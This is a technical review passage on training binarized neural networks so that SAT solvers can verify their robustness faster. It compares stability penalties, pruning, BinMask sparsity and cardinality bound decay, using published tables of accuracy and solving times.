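During training, Xiao and colleagues computed the bounds with interval arithmetic, which needs only matrix multiplications. This method never classifies an unstable neuron as stable, but it penalizes some neurons that are already stable. They reduced this error by using the fact that a ReLU is linear when it is always active. On MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, the refined bounds overcounted the unstable neurons in the third layer by up to 37%, compared with up to 129% for the plain bounds. The refinement doesn't apply directly to BNNs,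 where a stable neuron is a constant and not a linear function.

In one comparison on MNIST, a strong penalty cut the number of unstable neurons to 16% of the number without it and made verification 65 times faster, while test accuracy fell by one percentage point. Penalties that lowered test accuracy by less than half a point still made verification 4 to 13 times faster. The results were worse on CIFAR10, where at ε = 8/255 verification became 3.7 times faster but test accuracy fell from 50.7% to 40.5%. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later pursued a related aim in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*.

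### Adapting the penalty to BNNs

Narodytska and colleagues kept the penalty but made two changes to the way training handles the bounds. The first concerns the sign function between blocks. The bounds have to become bits before they enter the next block, so the training program computes

lb(x) = sign(hardtanh(lb(z))) and ub(x) = sign(hardtanh(ub(z))),

where x is the neuron's output and hardtanh clips a number to the range from −1 to 1. Clipping never changes a number's sign, so the resulting bits are the same as without it. What it does is make the path for the bounds match the path for ordinary examples, which also includes a hard tanh during training. Gradients then stop at bounds outside that range, just as they do for ordinary values.

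The second change is to batch normalization, which computes μ and σ from the current batch of examples. The bounds pass through the same layer, but the researchers excluded them from this calculation because they are extreme values, not sums computed from real images. Including them could shift the mean and inflate the standard deviation, and the network would then learn thresholds for data it never receives.

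When training with the stability penalty, they started from the weights of an already trained ternary network, because this gave better accuracy than starting from scratch. On average, about 40% of the signs became stable. The solver was three to six times faster, and solving times improved on all three datasets, with and without the L1 penalty on weights. The table compares networks trained without and with the stability penalty. Formula sizes are averages at ε = 5 grey levels.

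| Dataset | Weights | Test accuracy | Variables | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ternary | 96.4% → 95.9% | 63,000 → 42,000 | 224,000 → 146,000 |
| MNIST | ternary + L1 | 96.0% → 95.2% | 8,000 → 11,000 | 20,000 → 33,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ternary | 84.1% → 83.2% | 34,000 → 19,000 | 116,000 → 58,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | ternary + L1 | 83.7% → 82.9% | 34,000 → 12,000 | 115,000 → 33,000 |
| MNIST with background | ternary | 78.2% → 78.3% | 24,000 → 12,000 | 80,000 → 36,000 |
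| MNIST with background | ternary + L1 | 78.4% → 80.0% | 17,000 → 10,000 | 53,000 → 28,000 |

The two plain ternary networks for MNIST both have 32,000 non-zero weights, but the second network's formula is a third smaller, so overall sparsity does not explain the reduction. On Fashion-MNIST with the L1 penalty, the number of variables fell by almost two thirds although the number of non-zero weights rose slightly, from 35,000 to 37,000.

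The exception is MNIST with the L1 penalty, where the formula grew although both networks have 20,000 non-zero weights. Narodytska and colleagues don't explain the increase. The L1 network already had by far the smallest formula, and retraining with another penalty may have moved its remaining weights to neurons with longer constraints. Solving still became faster, which is further evidence that a formula's size only imperfectly predicts how hard it is to solve.

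Some of the speedup may come from the network becoming less robust. For the same two networks at ε = 5, the solver found adversarial images for 13 of 100 test cases without the stability penalty and 43 with it. These queries can be easier because the solver can stop at the first adversarial image it finds, whereas proving robustness requires ruling out all of them. The published averages don't separate the two kinds of query.

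More stable neurons could make a network less robust. If every hidden neuron were stable on an image, no perturbation could change the prediction, but when only some are stable, the prediction can depend heavily on the rest. The penalty also contains no term for the predicted class. Xiao and colleagues combined the penalty with adversarial training, and on MNIST the PGD accuracy of their networks stayed level or rose slightly. Narodytska and colleagues did not report adversarial training, so the two results don't show whether binarization or the training method accounts for the difference.

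Stability also didn't consistently help with counting adversarial perturbations. Among images known to have an adversarial perturbation, the share for which the counting program finished within ten minutes rose in two of the six settings and fell in four. The share of perturbations that succeeded hardly changed. On MNIST with the L1 penalty, it was 7% without the stability penalty and 5% with it, even though more images could be attacked.

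### Deleting neurons without changing the function

A verifier can delete some neurons from a trained BNN without changing any answer. Stable neurons are the most common case. Replacing one with a constant removes a literal from every constraint that contains it, and if that literal is true, the constraint's bound b also falls by 1. The shorter constraints may fix further neurons. A neuron that is constant for every possible input, because b is at most 0 or greater than n, can be deleted permanently, and the simplified network can be used for all images.

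Two neurons in the same layer compute the same function if they have the same literals and the same bound, even if their batch normalization constants differ, so one variable can replace both outputs. The two outputs cancel in a next-layer neuron if their weights there are opposite. If the weights are equal, the shared variable counts twice, and the encoding needs a copy of it, as in a sparse output layer.

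Ternary weights also produce disconnected neurons, whose outgoing weights are all zero. The verifier can delete such a neuron and its constraint, then do the same for any neuron in the previous layer that fed only the deleted one. A neuron that feeds the output layer can drop out of the comparison between two classes even if its outgoing weights are not zero. In the worked example, the second neuron has weight −1 in the scores of both A and B, so it cancels when the network compares them.

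These deletions don't change the network's predictions anywhere in the region where they are valid, so a proof about either the original or the smaller network in that region also holds for the other. Neither Narodytska and colleagues nor Jia and Rinard separately measured how much time it saves to delete duplicates or disconnected neurons.

A related exact method simplifies the counting and keeps all the neurons. *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (2017) compares solving times with and without these simplifications, which it calls counting optimizations. The queries tested whether two of a network's outputs could both be high for the same input. For a network with 784 inputs and three layers of 100 neurons, one query had not finished after 90 minutes without the optimizations and took just under 11 minutes with them. On traffic-sign networks with three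 layers of 500 neurons, the optimizations cut solving times from about ten and a half minutes to between four and five. With layers of 1,000 neurons, the plain encoding ran out of memory, while the optimized one took nine to ten minutes.

### Pruning neurons at a cost in accuracy

Lossy pruning deletes parts of the network that affect some predictions, and the network is usually retrained afterwards to recover accuracy. A proof about the pruned network does not apply to the original, so the pruned network has to be the one deployed. The evidence on how lossy pruning affects verification time comes from ReLU networks.

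Xiao and colleagues replaced a ReLU with the constant 0 if it was active on fewer than 10% of the training images, and with the identity function if it was inactive on fewer than 10%. On an MNIST network at ε = 0.1, this reduced the average number of unstable neurons from 503 to 278 and the average solving time from 11.7 to 6.4 seconds. Test accuracy fell by only 0.05 percentage points. A BNN version would replace a neuron with the bit it almost always outputs, but neither of the 2020 BNN papers includes a test of this.

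Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, compared deleting whole neurons with deleting single weights, using fully connected ReLU networks and three verification tools. Without pruning, complete tools mostly failed to finish within ten minutes, even on networks with about 50,000 connections. Deleting neurons helped every tool, and in some cases the tool could then verify all the networks in time. Deleting weights seemed to help only on small networks and at high pruning rates, such as 90%.

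Guidotti and colleagues trained with an L1 penalty on the scale factors of batch normalization, deleted the neurons with the smallest factors and then retrained. This ranking would not work unchanged for a BNN, because a binarized neuron's output depends only on the sign of α · (s − μ)/σ + γ, which stays the same if the scale factor α and the shift γ are both divided by 100. A small α matters only if γ is large enough relative to it to put the threshold outside the range of the sum s. The neuron's output is then constant, so the neuron can be deleted without changing what the network computes.

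Deleting weights doesn't reliably make a network easier to verify. In *VNN*, Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2023) examined nine ReLU networks from earlier work in which between 10% and 90% of the smallest weights had been set to zero, and found that none was easier to verify than the original. Their own method reduces the weights of a trained network layer by layer, while ensuring that a set of validation images keep their classes and that each neuron active or inactive on those images remains so.

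Most of the tests used incomplete verifiers, which benefit from sparsity because it reduces the approximation error they accumulate. The tests also included the exact verifier Marabou, with a limit of 600 seconds per image, on a network with two layers of 50 neurons. Of 1,800 queries, 954 timed out on the original network and 288 on the sparse one, although Marabou had solved 261 of those 288 on the original. For larger networks, more than three quarters of the cases timed out.

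### Removing filters and layers

Deleting a filter removes its constraints at every position. In conv-small on MNIST, each of the 16 filters in the first layer has 196 constraints. Deleting one of these filters also removes up to 16 of the 256 literals from every constraint in the second layer. If the bounds fall in proportion, the counters in the second layer shrink by about 12%.

Removing a whole layer deletes its constraints, their auxiliary variables and the bits that connect it to the next layer. The next layer then takes its inputs from the layer before the removed one, which may have more outputs. In the dense 623,000-weight network, the second and third hidden layers together need about 46 million auxiliary variables if every bound is half the number of inputs. Without the second layer, each of the third layer's 200 neurons would have 500 inputs instead of 300, and the total would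 fall to 25 million.

Removing a narrow or downsampling layer, however, can make the formula larger. In conv-small, the second convolutional layer reduces 3,136 bits to 1,568. Without it, each of the 100 neurons in the following layer would have twice as many inputs and a counter four times as large. Under the same assumptions, the affected part of the formula would grow from about 174 million to 492 million auxiliary variables.

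Removing a layer shortens the chain of deductions between the pixel bounds and the wrong class. Propagation has fewer places to stall, a conflict depends on fewer intermediate bits, and the interval bounds can loosen in fewer layers. But retraining also changes the weights and thresholds of the remaining layers, which may end up with more connections or fewer stable neurons if they have to compensate for the missing layer.

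How these effects balance is an open question. A limited search found no measurements of verification time before and after removing filters or layers, either for BNNs with a SAT solver or for ReLU networks. Comparing networks of different sizes can't replace such measurements. For undefended MNIST networks trained with the same sparsifying method, Jia and Rinard measured an average verification time of 0.002 seconds on conv-small and about 2,600 seconds on conv-large, where 70% of the queries reached the one-hour limit. Conv-large has three more layers, but it also has wider layers and 12 times as many weights, so the difference can't be attributed to depth.

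## Spreading sparsity evenly across layers

A convolutional filter produces a separate constraint at every position, so a network can have mostly zero weights and still produce a large formula if few of the zeros are in its convolutional layers. Jia and Rinard found that ternary quantization leads to such networks. When they used it to train conv-small on MNIST without adversarial examples, 81% of all weights became zero, but most of these were in the large fully connected layer. The first convolutional layer kept 84% of its weights and the second kept 60%. With their own method, BinMask, 84% of all weights were zero, and each layer had between 83% and 92% zeros.

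The table shows how the difference affects the formula. The literal counts are the layer sizes multiplied by the published sparsities, ignoring the padding at the edges of the image. The percentages are the shares of zero weights.

| Layer | Weights | Positions per weight | Literals if dense | Literals, ternary | Literals, BinMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 256 | 196 | 50,176 | 42,100 (16%) | 4,500 (91%) |
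| Second convolution | 8,192 | 49 | 401,408 | 240,800 (40%) | 40,100 (90%) |
| Fully connected | 156,800 | 1 | 156,800 | 25,100 (84%) | 26,700 (83%) |
| Output | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 640 (36%) | 80 (92%) |
| Total | 166,248 | – | 609,384 | about 309,000 | about 71,000 |

The two convolutional layers hold 5% of the weights but 74% of the possible literals. The BinMask network has only about a tenth fewer non-zero weights than the ternary one but less than a quarter as many literals. Most of the reduction is in the second layer, where the average constraint has 26 literals instead of 154. If the bounds fell in proportion, that layer's sequential counters would be 36 times smaller.

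The first layer needs almost no counting because BinMask leaves about 23 weights for its 16 filters, or 1.4 per filter, and a neuron with a single input needs none.

### Why one threshold affects layers differently

Jia and Rinard suggest two causes for the imbalance. One is that ternary quantization uses the same threshold T for every layer, although weights in convolutional and fully connected layers change differently during training. The share of weights that ends up below T therefore differs between layers.

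A single real number determines both the sign of a weight and whether the network keeps it. For the weight to change from +1 to −1, this number has to fall from above T to below −T, and the connection is missing while the number is between them. With T = 0.04, a number at 0.05 has to fall by more than 0.09 before the connection returns with the opposite sign. An L1 penalty makes the crossing harder because it pulls the number towards zero.

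This explanation is a hypothesis, and the comparison with BinMask does not test its two parts separately. Jia and Rinard also note that Song Han and colleagues saw convolutional layers stay denser when they pruned real-valued networks in 2015. A real-valued weight can change sign without jumping across a gap, so the gap can't be the only cause.

Using a separate threshold for each layer might correct the imbalance, but it would mean tuning four thresholds in conv-small and seven in conv-large.

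### How BinMask works

BinMask gives every weight W a second trainable number, the mask weight M. The network uses

q = sign(W) · (sign(M) + 1)/2.

The second factor is 1 if M is positive and 0 if M is negative. With W = −0.03 and M = 0.2, the network uses a weight of −1. If M falls to −0.1, the connection disappears, but W is still −0.03. After training, only the values of q go into the network and the formula.

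Training starts with random values for W and the mask weights. The program takes the absolute values of the mask weights, so every mask is positive and the network starts dense. The forward pass computes q from the current W and M, and the backward pass uses the straight-through estimator for both.

If g is the gradient of the error with respect to q, then the gradient for W is g multiplied by the mask, and the gradient for M is g · sign(W), apart from a factor of one half. M therefore rises if a connection with the current sign would reduce the error, and falls if it would increase the error. This also holds for a connection that is currently absent, so training can restore it.

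Weight decay pushes the network towards sparsity. It acts on the binarized mask, which is 1 for a connection the network keeps and 0 for one it has removed, so it lowers every positive M by the same amount and leaves negative ones unchanged. The network keeps a connection if the classification error pushes its M up strongly enough to offset the decay.

Jia and Rinard used a decay strength of only 10⁻⁷ in nearly all their BinMask networks. Such a small value probably works because they trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. If a connection hardly affects the error, most of its mask's gradient comes from the decay, and Adam enlarges it.

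BinMask has no threshold to tune, since the cut-off for M is always zero. A weight can also change sign directly, because W can cross zero while M stays positive. The drawback is that the classification error sends no gradient to W while a connection is absent, so the connection returns with its earlier sign.

The strength of the decay still needs some tuning. The default left too many weights in the undefended conv-large network on CIFAR10, so Jia and Rinard raised the decay 25-fold. BinMask also applies the same decay to every mask, so it doesn't directly optimize for evenness. A penalty on the size of the formula would multiply the decay on each mask by the number of positions that use the weight. In conv-small on MNIST, these factors would be 196, 49 and 1.

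### Verification times

Jia and Rinard compared the two methods with MiniSatCS, their modified SAT solver, which handles cardinality constraints without translating them into clauses. They ran it on 40 randomly chosen test images per dataset, with a limit of one hour per image. Each cell of the table lists the ternary network first and the BinMask network second. The adversarially trained MNIST conv-small network appears twice because there are two ternary versions to compare it with.

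| Network and dataset | Training | Test accuracy (%) | Zero weights (%) | Mean time (s) | Median time (s) | Timeouts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv-small, MNIST | undefended | 97.59 / 97.35 | 81 / 84 | 756.288 / 0.002 | 4.281 / 0.002 | 15 / 0 |
| conv-small, MNIST | adversarial, weak ternary decay | 94.72 / 94.31 | 80 / 94 | 186.935 / 0.001 | 0.105 / 0.001 | 5 / 0 |
| conv-small, MNIST | adversarial, strong ternary decay | 89.53 / 94.31 | 93 / 94 | 0.005 / 0.001 | 0.002 / 0.001 | 0 / 0 |
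| conv-small, CIFAR10 | undefended | 54.78 / 55.22 | 82 / 79 | 0.267 / 0.003 | 0.006 / 0.003 | 0 / 0 |
| conv-small, CIFAR10 | adversarial | 32.59 / 37.75 | 95 / 96 | 0.002 / 0.001 | 0.002 / 0.002 | 0 / 0 |
| conv-large, MNIST | undefended | 99.07 / 98.94 | 86 / 86 | 2,522 / 2,595 | 3,600 / 3,600 | 68 / 70 |
| conv-large, MNIST | adversarial | 96.89 / 98.88 | 91 / 82 | 2,828 / 2,443 | 3,600 / 3,600 | 78 / 65 |
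| conv-large, CIFAR10 | undefended | 69.25 / 67.46 | 89 / 94 | 823 / 300 | 1.860 / 3.201 | 20 / 5 |
| conv-large, CIFAR10 | adversarial | 34.60 / 53.91 | 94 / 88 | 242 / 206 | 0.047 / 0.052 | 5 / 5 |

On the undefended conv-small network for MNIST, BinMask cuts the mean verification time from 756 seconds with ternary weights to 0.002 seconds and lowers accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point. Six of the 40 ternary queries reached the time limit, and they account for 540 seconds of the ternary mean. The median falls from 4.281 to 0.002 seconds, a speedup of about 2,000 times, compared with almost 400,000 times for the mean. On CIFAR10, the mean falls by a factor of about 90 but the median only by a factor of two. BinMask therefore helps most on the few images for which the ternary network takes longest to verify.

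For the undefended MNIST pair, MiniSatCS proved 21 of the 40 images robust on the BinMask network and none on the ternary one. Verification was much faster on the BinMask network, even though those 21 proofs had to cover every permitted perturbation. On the undefended CIFAR10 networks, no image was robust under either method, so those times don't measure how long it takes to prove robustness.

The most careful comparison uses adversarially trained MNIST networks. Jia and Rinard trained one ternary network with weak decay to match the BinMask network's accuracy, and another with strong decay to match its sparsity. The BinMask network was far faster to verify than the first and almost five points more accurate than the second. MiniSatCS proved robustness for 30% of the images on the ternary network with weak decay, 35% on the one with strong decay and 52% on the BinMask network. Jia and Rinard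 conclude that BinMask also limits the network's capacity in a way that makes it more robust. However, the gap between 35% and 52% is only seven of the 40 images tested.

Each network comes from a single training run, so the tables don't show how much the times vary between runs. An earlier version of Jia and Rinard's paper gives some idea of this variation, because it reports different networks with the same layouts. In that version, the undefended ternary conv-small networks took 212 seconds on MNIST and 64 seconds on CIFAR10, while the BinMask networks took 0.001 and 0.003 seconds. BinMask was much faster in both versions, so the direction of the effect is well supported for conv-small. The exact ratios are not well supported, because the ternary CIFAR10 network's mean time differed by a factor of 240 between the versions.

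### Where BinMask is not enough

On conv-large, BinMask alone no longer makes verification fast. For the undefended MNIST networks, both methods average about 2,500 seconds. The shares of zero weights in the seven layers, from input to output, are

- 9, 21, 21, 28, 90, 87 and 41% with ternary quantization;
- 84, 61, 65, 61, 87, 86 and 70% with BinMask.

BinMask again spreads the zeros more evenly, but three of the four convolutional layers keep more than a third of their weights. The same calculation as for conv-small gives about 8.1 million literals for the ternary network and 4.1 million for the BinMask network. Halving the number of literals made no visible difference to the mean time, but the one-hour limit may hide a difference. About 70% of the queries on each network reached the limit, and each of these counts as 3,600 seconds no matter how much longer it would have taken.

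Jia and Rinard attribute the slow verification to high cardinality bounds, which average 115.3 in the ternary network and 119.4 in the BinMask network. These averages seem to count each filter once, however many positions it covers. On that count, the mean fan-in is about 220 for the ternary network and 230 for the BinMask network, roughly twice the mean bounds. If each filter were counted at every position, the BinMask network's mean fan-in would be only 84, well below its mean bound.

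If each filter counts once, fully connected neurons make up 1,024 of the 1,216 hidden units in the average. The mean bound then mostly reflects the two fully connected layers, which are about equally sparse under both methods, and the change in the convolutional layers barely affects it. Equal mean bounds are therefore weak evidence on their own. Better evidence for the explanation is that training the same layout with cardinality bound decay, a penalty on high bounds, makes verification much faster.

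The CIFAR10 results for conv-large are mixed. On the undefended networks, BinMask has a lower mean time and fewer timeouts but a higher median time. The adversarially trained networks are hard to compare. The BinMask network is 19 percentage points more accurate on unperturbed images, but MiniSatCS proved no images robust on it, compared with 10% on the ternary network.

### Evenness or fewer literals

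Moving zeros from a fully connected layer to a convolutional one both makes sparsity more even and reduces the number of literals, so the conv-small comparison can't show which of the two matters. A direct test would compare networks that have the same number of literals but distribute them differently across the layers.

Total sparsity is a poor guide to verification speed. The earlier version of Jia and Rinard's paper includes two CIFAR10 conv-small networks, one with 86% zero weights from ternary quantization and one with 80% from BinMask. The BinMask network has about 44% more non-zero weights, but the layer sparsities imply that it has about 100,000 literals and the ternary network about 480,000. The BinMask network was also about 1,200 times faster to verify, taking 0.31 seconds on average compared with 381 seconds.

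Most of the other results can be explained by the number of literals alone. With BinMask, conv-large on MNIST has 13 times as many literals as the ternary conv-small network that averaged 756 seconds, so its slow verification is expected. Ternary networks also verify quickly once they are sparse enough. Both adversarially trained conv-small networks with at least 93% zeros took 0.005 seconds or less. In those cases, the benefit of BinMask was about five points of accuracy.

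These two ternary networks don't show whether sparsity needs to be spread evenly, because their zeros may already be evenly spread. Their total sparsity doesn't determine how the zeros are distributed across layers. At 93% sparsity, the MNIST network has about 11,600 non-zero weights, more than the 8,448 weights in its convolutional layers, so those layers could be almost dense or almost empty.

Evenness could still matter separately from the number of literals. The solver has to carry its deductions from the pixels to the output through every layer, and one layer of long constraints may be enough to stop them. If so, a network with a single dense layer would be harder to verify than one with the same number of literals in shorter constraints throughout. The size of the speedup, several thousand times alongside a fourfold reduction in literals, does not identify its cause, because solving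 time can grow exponentially with the size of the formula and the BinMask networks also differ in robustness. The results support reducing the number of literals, and spreading zeros evenly is one effective way to do that in a convolutional network.

### Later work on sparse BNNs

Later papers on BNN verification cite the idea without developing it. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan et al., 2025) lists greater sparsity among the known ways to speed up verification, but contributes a solver whose proofs a separate program can check. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Yang, Đurašinović et al., 2024) describes MiniSatCS as a solver that exploits balanced sparsity. That description merges two parts of EEV, the solver and the training method. The balance comes from training, and other solvers can benefit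 from it too.

A limited search found only one later use of BinMask, in *Effective Neural Network L₀ Regularization With BinMask* (2023), where its inventors, Jia and Rinard, applied it to real-valued networks. They changed the procedure slightly, starting every mask weight at 0.3 and keeping the masks fixed for the first tenth of training, when the weights change most erratically. On the image classifiers ResNet32 and VGG19, up to 97% of the weights became zero without a statistically significant loss of accuracy. The mask penalty was either zero or 10⁻⁷, which suggests that training on classification error alone can switch off many connections.

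Training with BinMask took 3% longer than training a dense ResNet32 and 11% longer than training a dense VGG19. Jia and Rinard conclude that separating the mask from the weights is a key reason for BinMask's success. But their experiments compare BinMask with complete rival methods and don't isolate the effect of this separation. They also measure accuracy, not verification time.

The same search found no method that sets a separate sparsity target for each layer of a BNN. The closest is SBNN, which Schiavone, Galati and Zuluaga (2023) introduced in *Binary domain generalization for sparsifying binary neural networks*. It gives each layer its own two weight values, α and β, but uses one sparsity target for the whole network. On CIFAR10, a binarized ResNet-18 reached 90.94% accuracy at 95% sparsity and 88.87% at 99%, compared with 91.50% for the dense version.

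SBNN saves arithmetic on a device, but it would help a SAT solver less than these figures suggest, because a connection that it counts as removed has the weight α and not 0. Schiavone and colleagues write each weight as η · (v + ξ), where v is 1 for a kept connection and 0 for a removed one. The weighted sum of a neuron's inputs is then

η · (sum of the kept inputs) + ηξ · (sum of all inputs).

A processor can compute the second sum once and reuse it for all neurons with the same inputs. In the formula, every neuron still depends on all its inputs through the second sum, unless ξ is zero. The constraint also has two different coefficients, so it is no longer a plain count. An encoding could share the second sum between neurons, much as Narodytska and colleagues proposed for partial counts, but Schiavone and colleagues did not measure verification time.

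## Low cardinality bounds and the balance of neuron outputs

To make conv-large quick to verify, Jia and Rinard combined BinMask with cardinality bound decay (CBD), which adds to the training error a penalty on high bounds. On MNIST, it cut the average verification time for the same architecture from about 40 minutes to five milliseconds.

### Why a bound near n/2 is the hardest

Take a neuron with 20 literals that is on exactly when at most b of them are true. Jia and Rinard give three reasons why this constraint gets easier to solve as b moves away from 10.

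Reducing the cardinality bound b shrinks encodings that use a sequential counter. The counter needs about n·b auxiliary variables, so for n = 20, reducing b from 10 to 3 cuts their number from 200 to 60. This makes no difference to MiniSatCS, which uses no counter.

A low bound also lets the solver deduce the output earlier. With b = 10, the neuron is off once 11 literals are true and on once 10 are false. With b = 3, four true literals are enough to show that it is off, although it takes 17 false ones to show that it is on. If each literal is independently true or false with equal probability, the solver has to assign about 17 of the 20 literals on average before the output is determined at b = 10, but only about 8 at b = 3.

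A low bound helps less when the solver fixes the output before inferring the inputs. If b = 3 and y is true, three true literals force the other 17 to be false. If y is false, at least four literals must be true, but propagation can't set any of them to true until 16 others are false.

Finally, the output becomes more predictable. The entropy of a bit measures how uncertain its value is:

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p),

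where p is the probability that the neuron is on. It is 1 bit for a neuron that is on half the time and 0 for a constant one. There are 1,048,576 ways to assign 20 literals, and 616,666 of them have at most 10 true. With fair, independent literals, p is therefore 0.588 and the output carries about 0.98 bits. Only 1,351 assignments have at most 3 true literals, so at b = 3 the neuron is on about once in 776 cases and its output carries about 0.014 bits.

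Real activations are biased and correlated. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and hidden neurons in the same layer share inputs. Bias alone can cancel the effect of a low bound. If each of the 20 literals is true only 15% of the time, three are true on average, and "at most 3" holds in 65% of cases. The output's entropy is then 0.94 bits, close to the worst case of 1 bit. Solvers also don't choose assignments at random, so entropy is at best a rough guide to how hard a constraint is.

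### The penalty

For every binarized neuron, CBD adds

η · max(b − τ, 0)

to the training error. The factor η sets the strength of the penalty, and τ is a level below which bounds cost nothing. Jia and Rinard use τ = 5, so a neuron with a bound of 12 adds 7η and one with a bound of 4 adds nothing. Here b is the real-valued bound before rounding, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow. A negative τ would be pointless, because a neuron is already constant once its bound is below zero.

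Jia and Rinard penalize large b rather than b close to n/2, even though a bound close to n is as easy for the solver as one close to 0. They do this because every constraint has an equivalent form with the bound n − b. For example, "at least 18 of these 20 literals are true" means the same as "at most 2 of their negations are true". The network can represent either form, because changing the signs of all of a neuron's weights and of its batch normalization mean μ and scale α keeps the output the same and changes the bound from 18 to 2. The penalty therefore doesn't exclude any neuron that would be easy to verify. But gradient descent can't reverse all those signs in one step. It will probably push a bound of 18 down through 10 instead, so the constraint gets harder before it gets easier.

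A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, expected τ to affect both speed and accuracy and asked Jia and Rinard whether they had tried other values. They replied that they had tried several values, including 3, 5 and 10, and that 5 let them control the trade-off finely by changing η. Their reply included no results for the other values, so it is hard to judge how sensitive the method is to τ.

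### What η does to speed and accuracy

Jia and Rinard trained conv-large adversarially with BinMask, setting η to 0, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ and 5·10⁻⁴. On MNIST, going from no penalty to the strongest one lowered the mean bound from 148.3 to 2.7 and the mean verification time from 2,442.7 to 0.005 seconds. Natural accuracy fell from 98.88% to 96.26%. Without the penalty, 65% of the queries reached the one-hour limit, so the true speedup is larger than the ratio of these means.

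Natural accuracy fell much more on CIFAR10, from 53.91% to 35.17%. The mean time fell from 206 to 0.009 seconds, but this exaggerates the gain for a typical image, because two of the 40 queries timed out without the penalty and contributed 180 seconds to the mean of 206. In a separate comparison of training methods, the same paper lists a CBD network with 38.75% accuracy and the same mean time of 0.009 seconds. Its median time is 0.011 seconds, compared with 0.052 without CBD.

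The CIFAR10 network also became more robust. Its PGD accuracy rose from 15.32% to 24.69%, and in the separate comparison MiniSatCS proved robustness for 20% of the images with CBD and for none without it. Timeouts left only two images undecided, so they can't explain this difference. On MNIST, verifiable accuracy rose from 5% to 52%, but timeouts could explain much of that change because most queries on the network without CBD never finished. Another reviewer of Jia and Rinard's submission noticed no pattern in PGD accuracy as η varied, so a stronger penalty may not always make a network more robust.

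The earlier version of the paper reports similar experiments. It also gives the highest bound in each network, which turns out to be informative.

| Dataset | η | Mean bound | Highest bound | Zero weights (%) | Mean time (s) | Timeouts (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 235.4 | 561.6 | 72 | 2,200.5 | 60 | 99.01 |
| MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 8.1 | 61.9 | 83 | 1,332.4 | 30 | 98.73 |
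| MNIST | 5·10⁻⁴ | 3.4 | 11.6 | 88 | 0.318 | 0 | 97.05 |
| CIFAR10 | 0 | 334.7 | 771.4 | 68 | 3.343 | 0 | 53.51 |
| CIFAR10 | 10⁻⁵ | 14.5 | 66.7 | 86 | 3.642 | 0 | 48.17 |
| CIFAR10 | 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 | 33.9 | 81 | 0.048 | 0 | 42.35 |

Most of the reduction in the mean bound brought little or no speedup. On MNIST, the weak penalty divided the mean bound by 29 but reduced the mean time by only 40%. The strong penalty lowered the mean bound further, from 8.1 to 3.4, and verification became about 4,000 times faster. On CIFAR10, the weak penalty lowered accuracy by five points and didn't speed up verification. A small η may therefore not be worth the lost accuracy, and the mean bound alone is a poor predictor of solving time.

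CBD often removes weights as well, since a neuron with fewer inputs tends to have a lower bound. Sparsity may account for part of the speedup on MNIST, where the share of zero weights rose from 72% to 88%. It doesn't explain the last step on CIFAR10, where verification became 76 times faster even though the share of zeros fell from 86% to 81%. Similarly, among the undefended CIFAR10 networks in the published version, the CBD network has about twice as many non-zero weights as the one without CBD (88% zeros compared with 94%), but its mean time is 1.4 seconds instead of 300. Its accuracy is 63.18%, compared with 67.46%. Jia and Rinard conclude that CBD can't replace a sparsifying method, because it doesn't reliably increase sparsity.

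### Ternary weights and the few hardest neurons

CBD also speeds up verification for networks with ternary weights, but less than it does with BinMask. It made the ternary networks denser, so Jia and Rinard had to increase the weight decay fivefold to keep the sparsity comparable. The table shows their conv-large networks for MNIST. In the row marked "10 × CBD", η is ten times as large.

| Training | Method | Test accuracy (%) | Zero weights (%) | Mean bound | Highest bound | Mean time (s) | Median time (s) | Timeouts (%) |
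|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| undefended | ternary | 99.07 | 86 | 115.3 | – | 2,522 | 3,600 | 68 |
| undefended | ternary + CBD | 95.58 | 87 | 4.3 | 146.3 | 886 | 21.7 | 20 |
| undefended | ternary + 10 × CBD | 92.91 | 78 | 3.2 | 157.7 | 342 | 4.7 | 5 |
| undefended | BinMask + CBD | 96.88 | 89 | 3.8 | 22.3 | 0.664 | 0.028 | 0 |
| adversarial | ternary + CBD | 81.33 | 80 | – | 73.1 | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0 |
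| adversarial | BinMask + CBD | 96.26 | 87 | 2.7 | – | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0 |

With the same penalty, the undefended ternary and BinMask networks have similar mean bounds (4.3 and 3.8) and similar sparsity. But the highest bound is 146.3 in the ternary network and 22.3 in the BinMask network, and the ternary network takes over 1,300 times as long to verify on average. Increasing η tenfold lowered the ternary network's mean bound further and reduced its accuracy by another 2.7 points, but did not change the highest bound.

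A few hard neurons can probably account for most of the solving time, and an average over all neurons does not reveal them. In a sequential counter, a neuron with 292 literals and a bound of 146 needs about 43,000 auxiliary variables, about as many as 530 neurons with 20 literals and a bound of 4 need together. MiniSatCS avoids the counter, but it still has to assign at least 146 of that neuron's inputs before it can determine the output.

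The tenfold penalty slightly raised the highest bound, but the mean time still fell from 886 to 342 seconds, so the highest bound is not the whole explanation. The number of neurons with high bounds and the layers they are in probably matter too. A direct test would lower only the highest few bounds and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

The shape of the penalty may be partly responsible for these outliers. The penalty rises linearly above τ, so its gradient with respect to the bound is the same at 6 as at 150. A squared penalty would have the largest gradient at the highest bounds. The penalty's shape doesn't explain why ternary networks have more extreme outliers than BinMask networks, since both are trained with the same penalty. Jia and Rinard conclude from the comparison that BinMask makes low bounds easier to reach by training, but they don't identify the mechanism.

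### Why accurate networks tend to have balanced neurons

Researchers who train BNNs for accuracy usually want each neuron to be on for about half of all inputs. A network can have this balance without having its sparsity spread evenly across layers, and vice versa.

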